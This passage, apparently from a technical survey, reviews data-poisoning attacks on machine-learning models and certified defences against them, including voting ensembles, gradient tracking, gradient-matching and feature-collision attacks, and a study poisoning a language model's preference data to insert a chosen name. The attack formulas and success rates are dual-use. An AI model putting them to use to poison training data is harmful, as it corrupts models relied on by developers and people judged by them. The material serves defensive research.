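Checking 10,000 people this way took 383.5 seconds, because each person requires a separate worst-case calculation. Meyer and colleagues also tried a shortcut that took 30.7 seconds. They computed the lowest and highest value that each coefficient could take and tested every person against this "box" of coefficients. The box is too large, because the false labels that push one coefficient to its limit usually differ from those that push another to its limit. In one comparison with 2% of the labels in doubt, 80% of the test cases were safe, but the shortcut could not prove any of them safe.

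### When any linear classifier will do

Least squares is easy to analyse because each label contributes separately to the prediction. Gupta and colleagues do not assume a particular training method, so the developer might end up with any linear classifier. They define the robustness of a test point as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the training labels, including the changed ones, and gives the test point the label the attacker wants.

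Under this definition the labels interact, which is why the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a network of dots and connecting lines into training data, with a record labelled "no" for each dot and a record labelled "yes" for each line. The classifier can give the target the wanted answer only if the attacker relabels the record for at least one end of every line. The smallest attack is therefore the smallest set of dots that touches every line, and finding such a set is a known NP-complete problem.

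Their tool, RobustRange, instead computes a lower and an upper bound on the number. For the lower bound, it splits the training data into small parts. For each part, it calculates exactly the minimum number of records that any classifier giving the target the wanted label must misclassify. The sum of these minimums is never too high. For the upper bound, the tool adds more copies of the target, with the wanted label, than there are training records. It then trains a classifier on the result and counts the original records that the classifier gets wrong.

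Gupta and colleagues ran it on 15 datasets. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to about 31%, for loan applications. One handwritten 0 could be classified as a 4 if two of 1,404 training labels changed. For Census Income, the largest dataset, the average upper bound was 2,542 of 80,136 labels, or about 3%. The lower bound was 0 for the median test point and above 500 for only 5% of test points. The number of label changes needed to change the prediction for a typical person in that dataset could therefore be almost anywhere from a few to a few thousand.

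The lower bound is weak partly because the parts are small. A linear classifier with several hundred features can usually fit a few hundred records whatever their labels are, so a part of that size adds nothing to the sum. For essay scoring, with 300 or 768 features per essay, the average lower bound was 0.

The definition can also overstate robustness, because it counts every training record that the new classifier misfits, including those that any linear classifier would get wrong. Suppose the best ordinary classifier for the census data misfits 2,000 records, and the best one that gives the target the wanted label misfits 2,010. The robustness is then 2,010, although the error counts differ by only ten and a few false labels might be enough to change the prediction. Such ordinary errors probably make up much of the average upper bound of about 3,800 labels for one dataset of 18,000 tweets.

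The definition can also make an attack look easier than it is. It requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may produce a different one. Gupta and colleagues tested this by changing the labels their tool had selected and retraining. This produced the wanted prediction in only 17% of cases for the digit dataset and 33% for Census Income. The rate ranged from 17% to 55% across the five datasets with the smallest upper bounds relative to their size, but was above 90% for most of the others. The small upper bounds are therefore the least reliable. For example, the two label changes prove that some classifier would mistake the 0 for a 4, but training on the altered data might well not produce that classifier.

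### Certificates from a vote

Gupta and colleagues split the data to measure how robust a prediction is. Splitting can also protect a prediction, as in the voting learners of Gao, Hanneke and their colleagues. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a practical method for neural networks. The method assigns each training record to one of $k$ parts using a fixed function of the record's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. It then trains one model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. Because a record's assignment doesn't depend on the other records, adding or removing one record changes only one part and so at most one vote.

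Suppose 230 models vote on a loan application, 140 for approval and 90 for refusal. One poisoned record can at worst turn one approval into a refusal, which narrows the gap of 50 votes by two. After 25 such records the vote is tied at 115 each. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the lower number. If that is approval, the decision withstands any 25 poisoned records. If it is refusal, the tie already flips the decision, and the certificate covers only 24. In general, if $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the certificate is

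$$\rho(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The 25 records are ones the attacker adds or deletes. Altering a record counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition, because the altered record may end up in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only 12 altered records. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can change labels but not inputs. It sorts the inputs and divides them into parts without using their labels, so a false label affects only one part and counts once. Every model can also learn general features from all the inputs, because the attacker cannot change them.

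The table gives their results for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). The last column gives the budget against which half of the test images have a certified, correct prediction.

| Data and attacker | Parts | Records per part | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any poison | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
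| Digits, any poison | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs, any poison | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs, any poison | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs, labels only | 50 | 1,000 | 90.89% | 25 |
| Photographs, labels only | 1,000 | 50 | 89.02% | 392 |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so large certificates need many models, each trained on few records. A model can learn something about digits from 20 images, but 200 photographs are too few, and the median certificate for photographs falls from 9 to 5 as the number of parts rises from 50 to 250. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each record in several models, a method called *Finite Aggregation*. Wang and colleagues point out that if the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds and the individual models learn from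 as few records as possible, no defence can beat such votes by more than a constant factor.

### What a certified-accuracy curve describes

Researchers usually report certificates as a certified accuracy curve. For each poisoning budget, the curve shows the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate for at least that budget.

In a hypothetical test set of five loan applicants, the vote gets one wrong, and the other four have certificates of 2, 6, 9 and 25 records. Certified accuracy is 80% for budgets up to 2 records, 60% up to 6, 40% up to 9, 20% up to 25, and zero after that. The curve drops each time the budget exceeds one applicant's certificate, so it shows how certificates are distributed across individuals, much as a survival curve shows how lifetimes are distributed.

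Such a curve gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, not a forecast. Levine and Feizi let the attacker spend the whole budget separately on each test input, so any single model poisoned within the budget is at least as accurate as the curve indicates, and probably much more so. In the example, certified accuracy at a budget of 10 is 20%, which means that ten poisoned records would leave at least one applicant with the right decision.

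The curve also does not show which inputs have which certificates. Two ensembles with identical curves may protect different people, so an applicant who wants to know how secure their own decision is needs the vote count for their file.

### Why the certificates are cautious

A prediction with a certificate of 25 may still hold with 26 or more poisoned records, and in practice ensembles seem to withstand far more than they can guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this on a small language model, OLMo-1B, with an attack meant to insert a chosen name into its answers. The attack altered 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer. At a low randomness setting, it succeeded for the name "Trump" in 35.7% of cases when one model trained on all the data, but in only 1.49% when 20 models trained on separate parts and voted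 on each word or word fragment. The poison would almost certainly have reached all 20 parts, and by Levine and Feizi's formula 20 votes can never guarantee a prediction against more than 10 poisoned records.

Levine and Feizi's formula is conservative because it assumes that one false label could change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels it would take to move each model's vote to each other class. They then look for the set of vote changes that alters the outcome with the fewest false labels. In the loan example, with ties going to approval, an attacker has to change 26 votes. If changing each model's vote takes at least three false labels, the attack needs at least 78, and the certificate rises from 25 to 77 labels.

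To find these numbers, Mohgaonkar and colleagues returned to the weighted sum of labels. Training a neural network with infinitely wide layers is mathematically equivalent to using a kernel method, which compares the new input with every training input. If such a network is trained with a squared-error loss, its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, much as in least squares. With another common loss and strong enough regularisation, the records' weights differ only because of their similarity to the new input. In the two-class case, the best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one after another, until the prediction changes.

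With this method, a few models trained on large parts of the data certified predictions against more false labels than many models trained on small parts. The median correctly classified photograph was certified against 219 false labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. For the digits, the median was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. As the parts get smaller, a single false label can change a model's vote, and the new certificate reduces to the old one. A single model without any vote still certified some photographs against 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas Levine and Feizi's certificates stop at 500.

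These certificates cover only false labels and are exact only for networks of infinite width. The output of a real network differs from that of an infinitely wide one by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the number of units in the narrowest layer, so a prediction near the boundary may fall outside the guarantee. The network for the photographs was also very simple, with one hidden layer that lacked the usual non-linear step, and it used features from another network that had learned from the images without labels.

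### Tracking every parameter through training

No formula gives the final parameters of an ordinary neural network of finite width. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. In each step, the algorithm takes a batch of records, computes each record's gradient (the direction and strength with which that record pushes each parameter), and moves the parameters according to the average. A poisoned record directly changes the step that uses it and indirectly changes all later steps, because they start from the altered parameters.

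*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a range for each parameter during training instead of a single value. Each range starts as just the parameter's initial value. At every step, the method computes the lowest and highest average gradient that any permitted poisoning could produce, given the current ranges, and widens the ranges to match. The final ranges form a box that contains every model the attacker could have caused. The method then computes, for one test input, the lowest and highest score that any model in the box could give each class. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, no permitted poisoning can flip the prediction.

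How fast the ranges grow depends on the batch size. Suppose every gradient lies between −1 and 1, each batch has 100 records, and the attacker replaces one of them. The average gradient changes by at most 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, this directly shifts the parameter by at most 0.002 per step, so after 100 steps the range may extend 0.2 to either side. The range actually grows faster, because a wider range of parameters also allows a wider range of gradients. With 1,000 records per batch, the direct effect would be a tenth as large.

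The box has the same weakness as the one Meyer and colleagues drew around their coefficients. Sosnin and colleagues choose the worst poisoned records separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose one set for all of them. They also let the attacker use the full budget again in every batch. They found that useful guarantees often require large batches or short training, and that the ranges are especially loose with more than two classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless after a few training steps.

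Sosnin and colleagues measured this looseness in a small experiment. They trained a model with ten parameters on 128 points in two interlocking crescents and let the attacker flip one label. The approximate ranges of the ten parameters totaled 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute, while the exact ranges totaled 15.3 and took 54 minutes. Retraining with each of the 128 possible flips confirmed the exact ranges, since for every parameter at least one flip reached each end. Even the exact ranges failed to certify some safe inputs, because they include combinations of parameter values that no single flip can produce.

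The fast version can handle larger models, though in the largest cases only part of the network was trained. For scans of the retina, Sosnin and colleagues started from a trained network with two convolutional layers and retrained only its last layer, using batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the number of images per batch that could have false labels reached about 600. They also retrained the final layers of a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. On handwritten digits, voting among 3,000 models gave stronger certificates than tracking the ranges at every budget they tested, but it took about 20 hours of computing instead of a few seconds.

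All of these guarantees assume that training with and without poison starts from the same initial parameters, uses the same settings, and takes the records in the same order. They therefore hold for one seed, and a developer who retrains with a different seed needs a new certificate. Levine and Feizi also fix the seed of every model in their vote for this reason.

### Exact answers for very small models

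The box causes errors because it separates the parameters from the prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the attack, the training and the test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each training record, a variable that is 0 or 1 indicates whether the attacker changes the record, and other variables hold its new values. Equations describe each training step, from the model's outputs through the gradients to the updated parameters. The last equations compute the final model's predictions on the test inputs.

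The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. If the attack's damage reaches that limit, the attack is provably the worst possible and the guarantee is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, but it may overstate the possible damage. As before, the result holds for one seed and one order of the data.

The method requires a great deal of computation. Sosnin and colleagues tested only models with a single linear layer, on 80 records of iris flowers, 100 points arranged in two crescents, and 320 records of diabetes patients. With an hour per problem, they could prove that they had found the worst attack on the crescents only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Earlier methods based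 on ranges had a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, so they gave no useful guarantee.

These experiments measured damage to the whole model, as either test errors or training loss. The same equations would work for one chosen input if the attacker's goal were to change its prediction. Sosnin and colleagues require one set of poisoned records to cause all the errors at once, so the accuracy they certify is the worst that a single poisoned model can have, unlike a certified-accuracy curve from a vote.

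## Attack experiments on single images

Exact calculations still work only for very small models. For networks that classify photographs, researchers instead poison the training data, retrain the network, and count how often the prediction for one chosen image changes to the label the attacker wants. Most of these experiments use clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

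### Feature collision and bullseye polytope

An image classifier first converts the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer then separates the classes with linear boundaries. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features. Feature collision exploits this, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). To get a plane classified as a frog, the attacker starts from an ordinary frog image $b$ and searches for a poison image $p$ that still looks like $b$ but has nearly the same features as the plane $t$:

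$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the poison closer to the original frog. Human reviewers see a frog and label it correctly. Training then moves the decision boundary so that the model classifies the poison as a frog, and the model often classifies the plane as a frog too because its features are almost the same.

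The attack works best in transfer learning, where the developer takes a pretrained network, keeps its features fixed, and trains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues attacked 1,099 test images of dogs and fish in this setting, using one poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. The model's accuracy, 99.5% without poison, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801), which made the attack easier because the layer could always fit the poison.

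A single poison image failed when all the layers were retrained. The early layers changed until the poison's features returned to those of other frogs, while the target plane's features stayed among those of other planes. With 50 poison images, each containing a faint copy of the target, attacks meant to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded about 60% of the time.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced a variant called convex polytope, in which the target's features are a weighted average of the features of several poison images. If all the poisons lie on one side of a linear boundary, any weighted average of them lies there too. But if one poison has most of the weight, the target sits near the edge of the region the poisons enclose, and a small change in the features can move it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) therefore gives every poison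 the same weight, which puts the target at the centre. Fixed weights also simplify the search, with ten poison images taking seven minutes to make, compared with 603 for convex polytope.

### Gradient matching

If attackers controlled the labels, they could simply add the plane to the training set with the label "frog". Each training step on that record would then move the parameters in the direction that makes "frog" more likely for the plane. In gradient matching, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew* (2020), the attacker slightly alters ordinary frog images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attacker minimises

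$$1-\cos\Big(\nabla_w\,\ell\big((x_t,y_p);w\big),\ \sum_{i}\nabla_w\,\ell\big((x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i);w\big)\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is the plane, $y_p$ is the wanted label "frog", and $\Delta_i$ is the small change to frog image $x_i$. The expression is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. When it is close to 0, ordinary training on the frogs also teaches the network that the plane is a frog.

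The attacker can match the gradients only on a network they already have, not for every set of parameters the developer's training will pass through. Geiping and colleagues checked how well the match carried over to a new network. In the poisoned model, the two gradients on average pointed in broadly the same direction throughout training. In a clean model, they soon pointed in opposing directions, so training on clean data made the false label less likely.

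Gradient matching involves every layer, so it still works when the developer trains from scratch. It succeeded in 90% of runs against ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, when 1% of the training images were altered, compared with 3.75% for bullseye polytope and 1.25% for feature collision. Each figure averages ten random targets with eight retrained networks per target. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, altering 0.05% of them gave an 80% success rate against the same type of network.

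### Averages over random targets

These rates depend heavily on the experimental setup. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) introduced a benchmark for comparing attacks under equal conditions. Each trial uses a randomly chosen target image, class the attacker wants it assigned to, and set of images to alter. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The table gives the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 trials. In the "unknown network" column, the developer uses a different type of network from the one the attacker used to prepare the poison.

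| Attack | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The 26% success rate for gradient matching is an average over three types of network. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, which the attacker had used to prepare the poison, but in only 25% and 8% of trials on the other two.

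Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in roughly its original setting. Its success rate fell to 4% when they replaced the network with ResNet-18, and to 7% when they mirrored the target image after preparing the poison. Such an attack therefore applies to one exact file and may fail on another photograph of the same object.

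With the poisoned share fixed at 1%, increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images lowered the success rate of the convex polytope attack from 100% to 26% but raised that of feature collision from 46% to 78%.

The benchmark uses only one network per trial, so its averages cannot show whether all images are equally vulnerable or whether attacks always succeed on some and never on others.

### Nine hundred attacks on planes

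Xu and colleagues could separate these cases because they trained eight networks for each attack. They used gradient matching to target each of the nine wrong labels for the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set, a total of 900 attacks. The attacker knew the type of network and the clean data, and altered 1% of the training images.

The average success rate was 78.94%, with 58.67% of the attacks (528) succeeding in all eight runs and 17.44% (157) succeeding in at most three. Chance alone cannot explain this spread. If every attack had a 78.94% chance of success in each run, only about 15% would succeed all eight times and about 1% would succeed three times or fewer. The average describes few of the attacks well, because 528 always succeeded and the rest succeeded in about half of their runs on average.

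### Ergodic prediction accuracy

To predict which images would resist, Xu and colleagues looked at how clean models learn. They expected an image to be hard to poison if clean models classify it correctly from early in training, whatever the seed. Their measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions over many training runs and all stages of training:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\#\{(r,j):\ \hat y_{r,j}=y_t\}}{R\,J}$$

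Here $\hat y_{r,j}$ is the label that the clean model from run $r$ predicts for the target after $j$ passes through the training data, and $y_t$ is the true label. The numerator counts the correct predictions, and the denominator is the number of runs $R$ times the number of passes $J$. With 100 runs of 40 passes each, every CIFAR-10 image gets 4,000 predictions. One car with an EPA of 0.9988 had about five errors, and attacks on it succeeded in 22% of runs. Attacks succeeded in 90% of runs for a car with an EPA of 0.6775 and in 99% for one with an EPA of 0.0275.

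A larger test covered the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. Each image was attacked eight times with each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 72,000 runs. For planes, gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of runs on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA images. Planes were an extreme case, and the gap was much smaller for classes that are easy to poison, such as dogs.

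The images that are hard to attack seem to be concentrated at the very top of the EPA scale. When the wanted label was "bird", attacks succeeded in 46.8% of runs on plane images with an average EPA of 0.9955, but in 90.5% on plane images with an average of 0.9249. The jump was similar for VGG-13, another type of network, where the success rate for one wanted label was 9.4% on high-EPA images, 96.9% on images in the middle and 100% on low-EPA images. EPA is therefore much better for identifying a small group of resistant images than for ranking the rest.

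### The wanted class and the budget

Success also depends on which label the attacker wants. Averaged over the selected plane images, the success rate was 57% for the hardest label and 74% for the easiest. The range was 67% to 93% for ships, but only 92% to 99% for cats. An attacker who only needs an image to be misclassified can choose whichever of the nine wrong labels is easiest for that image.

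EPA made little difference for dogs when the attacker could alter 1% of the training images, because nearly every attack succeeded. It made a larger difference when the attacker could alter fewer images.

| Share of training images altered | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

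In another experiment, with ten images per group, Xu and colleagues let the attacker alter more training images when targeting high-EPA images. The attack succeeded 63.8% of the time with 1% of the training images altered and 72.5% with 5% (2,500 images). Low-EPA images were easier targets, and altering 0.1% of the training images (50 images) gave a 70% success rate.

They conclude that the difficulty of an attack depends largely on the target and that a bigger budget cannot fully make up for a difficult target. The experiment supports this only for gradient matching. An attacker who controls the labels can usually flip a prediction with a few mislabelled copies of the target, and a better clean-label attack might achieve more with 2,500 images.

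### Predictors that need no true label or attack

EPA requires the true label, which a developer usually doesn't have for a new input. The dominant prediction score (DPS) replaces it with whichever label the clean models predicted most often:

$$\text{DPS}=\max_{y}\ \frac{\#\{(r,j):\ \hat y_{r,j}=y\}}{R\,J}$$

DPS equals EPA when the most frequent label is the true one, which was the case for 80.24% of all CIFAR-10 test images and 99.55% of the 20% with the highest DPS. The two measures differ most for an image that clean models consistently get wrong. Its EPA near 0 suggests an easy target, but its DPS near 1 suggests a hard one.

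Neither measure takes the wanted label into account. For that, Xu and colleagues define the poisoning distance. They start from the clean model's parameters $w_c$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the target with the false label $y_p$. The distance is the smallest single step against this gradient that makes the model predict the false label:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_p\}$$

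They use binary search to find the smallest step that changes the prediction to $y_p$. The search starts with a step of 1 and doubles it until the prediction changes. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest step known to fail and the smallest known to work, until the two are no more than 0.0001 apart. When the initial step of 1 works, the search takes 15 tests in all.

The method assumes that every step larger than a successful one also works, which may be false for a neural network. If the model predicted "frog" for steps from 0.03 to 0.05 and again from 0.1 upwards, the search would miss the lower range and return 0.1. The parameters move by the step size $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, so two images with the same $\delta$ can require parameter changes of different sizes.

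*Not All Samples Are Equal*, an earlier version of the work, included EPA, the poisoning distance and a predictor based on the budget, but not DPS.

### The budget lower bound

The budget predictor, $\tau$, estimates how much poison it would take to produce the altered parameters $w_p=w_c-\delta g$. It comes from a theorem that Lu, Kamath and Yu proved in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). Let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poison records divided by the number of clean ones. Training can settle on $w_p$ only if the gradients of the clean data $D_c$ and the poison $D_p$ cancel there. Taking the inner product with $w_p$ gives

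$$\langle w_p,\,g(D_c)\rangle+\varepsilon\,\langle w_p,\,g(D_p)\rangle=0$$

where $g(D)$ is the average gradient over a dataset. For a neural network, the argument uses only the weights and gradients of the last layer. With the usual logarithmic loss and $c$ classes, the second inner product cannot be lower than $-W\big(\tfrac{c-1}{e}\big)$. Here $W$ is Lambert's function, which gives the number $s$ for which $se^s$ equals a stated value. The budget must therefore satisfy

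$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\,g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big(\frac{c-1}{e}\big)},\ 0\right\}$$

Xu and colleagues print the denominator as $W(c-1/e)$, which appears to be a misprint for $W\big(\tfrac{c-1}{e}\big)$. The limit in the proof is the minimum of $te^t/\big(\tfrac{1}{c-1}+e^t\big)$ over all $t$. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum of $-s$, where $se^s=(c-1)/e$, so $s=W\big(\tfrac{c-1}{e}\big)$. For two classes, this formula gives about 0.28, which matches the separate result of Lu and colleagues for logistic regression, while the printed one gives about 0.76.

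For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correct denominator is about 1.10 and the printed one is about 1.72. If the calculations used the printed formula, every $\tau$ for CIFAR-10 is about 36% too low. The images' ranking by $\tau$ would not change.

More seriously, $\tau$ is not a lower bound on the budget needed to flip an image. The theorem concerns one particular set of parameters, and many others would also give the image the label the attacker wants, some perhaps with less poison. When Lu and colleagues halved all the parameters of a logistic regression model, its predicted classes stayed the same, but $\tau$ fell from 1.15 to 0.54. The theorem also assumes that the attacker adds records to intact clean data, whereas Xu and colleagues altered existing records. So $\tau$ may be useful for ranking targets, but unlike a certificate, it does not guarantee that a prediction will withstand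 a given amount of poison.

### How well the predictors work

Comparing the highest and lowest scores can make a predictor look stronger than it is for ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues also chose 200 planes at random and calculated each score's correlation with attack success. A correlation of −1 means success falls in a perfect straight line as the score rises, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

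| Attack | EPA | DPS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | −0.144 | −0.095 |
| Bullseye polytope | −0.511 | −0.390 |

Squaring these correlations shows that EPA accounts for about 2% of the variation in success for gradient matching and 26% for bullseye polytope. DPS accounts for less than 1% for gradient matching, and with only 200 images the true correlation could be zero. Neither measure is much help in predicting whether gradient matching will succeed on a randomly chosen image of a plane, although Xu and colleagues call DPS a reliable substitute for EPA.

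The weak correlation is consistent with the large gap between the extreme groups. If only the few images at the top of the scale are hard to poison, a random sample contains few of them, and a straight line fits the relation poorly.

The model's confidence at the end of training is no substitute for EPA. When planes were attacked to make the model label them "bird", the lower-EPA group was easier to poison, even though its average final confidence was 0.9999, compared with 0.9985 for the high-EPA group. However, Xu and colleagues had selected the lower-EPA images for confidence above 0.98, so the test covers only images about which the model was nearly certain.

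Over a wider range, images classified with low confidence may still be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues succeeded on 70% of the 50 correctly classified plane images with the lowest confidence, compared with 53% of random targets. The random sample had only 30 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

The poisoning distance and $\tau$ did somewhat better at comparing wanted labels. The average poisoning distance was correctly larger for the hardest label than for the easiest in eight of the ten classes, and $\tau$ also ranked the two labels correctly in eight. Both failed for horses. Xu and colleagues also report that the two scores separate images with similar EPA. They compared pairs of wanted labels for the same image and found that larger differences in success went with larger differences in $\delta$. But they averaged the differences in $\delta$ before correlating them,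 which hides how often the score is wrong about an individual pair.

EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The table shows the success of gradient matching for two labels the attacker wanted the model to predict.

| Images | First wanted label | Second wanted label |
|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| Middle EPA | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Low EPA | 25.0% | 53.1% |

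The low-EPA images were the hardest targets, although they should have been the easiest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network had too few images per class to learn stable predictions. The number of classes may also matter, because a clean model's uncertain predictions can be spread over many labels other than the one the attacker wants. The groups were probably also tiny, since every rate is a multiple of 1/32, which fits four images with eight runs each.

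No independent group appears to have replicated these experiments. Xu and colleagues name several possible alternatives to EPA that they have not tested. One is the variance of gradients, which other researchers use to rank images by how hard they are to classify. Others come from methods for detecting unusual inputs.

### Images that clean models already get wrong

If the clean model already classifies a plane as a bird, an attack meant to produce that label succeeds without any poison. Xu and colleagues excluded such cases when they compared target labels, removing 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label. They mention no such exclusion for the 900 attacks on planes, the comparison of 47.28% with 93.83%, the correlations or the VGG-13 results.

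The effect on the main comparison is probably small. Suppose all 1,135 combinations belonged to low-EPA images, making up a quarter of the low-EPA total, and all counted as successes. If the share were the same for planes, the success rate on the remaining low-EPA combinations would still be about 92%. High-EPA images are almost never misclassified before the attack, so the 47.28% success rate hardly changes.

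The low-EPA group has another problem that this exclusion would not solve. For about 20% of the test images, or roughly 200 per class, the label that clean models predicted most often was wrong. Almost all of the 50 images with the lowest EPA in each class are probably among them. The 93.83% therefore mostly measures how easily an attacker can replace one error with another. For example, an attack that changes the prediction for a car from "truck" to "ship" counts as a success, even though the original prediction was already wrong.

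The transfer-learning experiment is a cleaner comparison because Xu and colleagues used only images that all the clean models classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%. Low-EPA images are therefore easier to poison even when the clean model classifies them correctly.

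In the same experiment, bullseye polytope lowered the probability of the true label by an average of 0.50 for high-EPA images and 0.75 for low-EPA ones. Feature collision lowered it by 0.05 and 0.20, respectively. These figures come from a single attack run per image, so they are less precise than averages over several runs.

The VGG-13 results for bullseye polytope look more doubtful. The attack succeeded in 66% to 69% of runs on low-EPA images and in 0% to 3% on images with high or middle EPA. In the benchmark, however, it succeeded in only 2.3% of trials on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Many of the successes on low-EPA images may be errors that the clean model already made. The correlation of −0.511 for the same attack could have a similar cause if those networks were also trained from scratch.

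### Two meanings of "worst case"

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets, because an average over random images overstates how well an attack works in the attacker's worst case. A new attack that succeeds on high-EPA planes far more often than 47% of the time is a real advance, but success on low-EPA planes is only weak evidence of one.

An attacker who can choose among many files or victims will pick one whose prediction flips reliably, and low success rates on other inputs don't protect that victim. The average success rate of 78.94% understates the danger to the plane images in the 528 attacks that succeeded every time. Single inputs differ in how vulnerable they are, as groups of people do, so a defender needs to know the highest success rate over the inputs and wrong labels that matter.

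Xu and colleagues recommend that defenders use EPA to find the most vulnerable inputs and protect them first, for example by manual inspection. Their results suggest that this would miss most of the successful attacks. The 5% of planes with the lowest EPA would probably include about five of the first 100, and those five would account for at most about 45 of the 528 attacks that always succeeded. Since most planes are easy to attack, it might be more useful to identify the few that are safe and treat the rest as vulnerable.

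The developer would also need the input in advance and a training set known to be clean. A developer who has such a set can avoid the attack by training on it alone, so EPA is mainly useful for judging the risk before adding data from untrusted sources. The developer can compute a certificate from a vote even if the training set already contains poison.

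## Attack experiments on groups of people

A subpopulation attack has to work on people the attacker has never seen, such as any divorced person who works in a repair trade, while an attack on a single photograph depends on one exact file.

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues measure the result with two quantities. Target damage is the accuracy that the group $G$ loses:

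$$\text{target damage}=\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]-\Pr[f_c(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]$$

Here $f_c$ is the clean model, $f_p$ the poisoned one, and $y$ the right answer for input $x$. Collateral damage is the same difference for everyone outside the group. Like overall accuracy, both are net figures, so they understate how many predictions have changed.

### Matching and clustering

The attacker starts with a sample of data similar to the training data and can form a group from it in two ways. One is to match attributes, for example by selecting everyone with the same education, race and sex. The other is clustering, in which the attacker trains a network on the sample, computes the network's features for each record, and uses a standard algorithm to sort the records into, say, 100 groups with similar features. In both cases the attacker then takes group members' records from the sample, gives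 them a wrong label and adds them to the training data. The ratio $\alpha$ is the number of these poison records divided by the number of clean records in the group, so $\alpha=2$ means 80 poison records for a group of 40.

Clustering usually did more damage, probably because it finds inputs that the model already treats alike. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 18.7 percentage points of accuracy when Jagielski, Severi and colleagues clustered the images by raw pixels, and 32.7 points when they used features from the network's last layer. The clusters don't always match categories that people would recognise. One cluster of face photographs, for example, contained mostly older white men but also a few other people.

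An attacker with a fixed list of targets also succeeds more often when the targets belong to one cluster. Gradient matching against 30 images at once succeeded on 13.4% of them when they came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they were random members of one class.

### Damage in the income data

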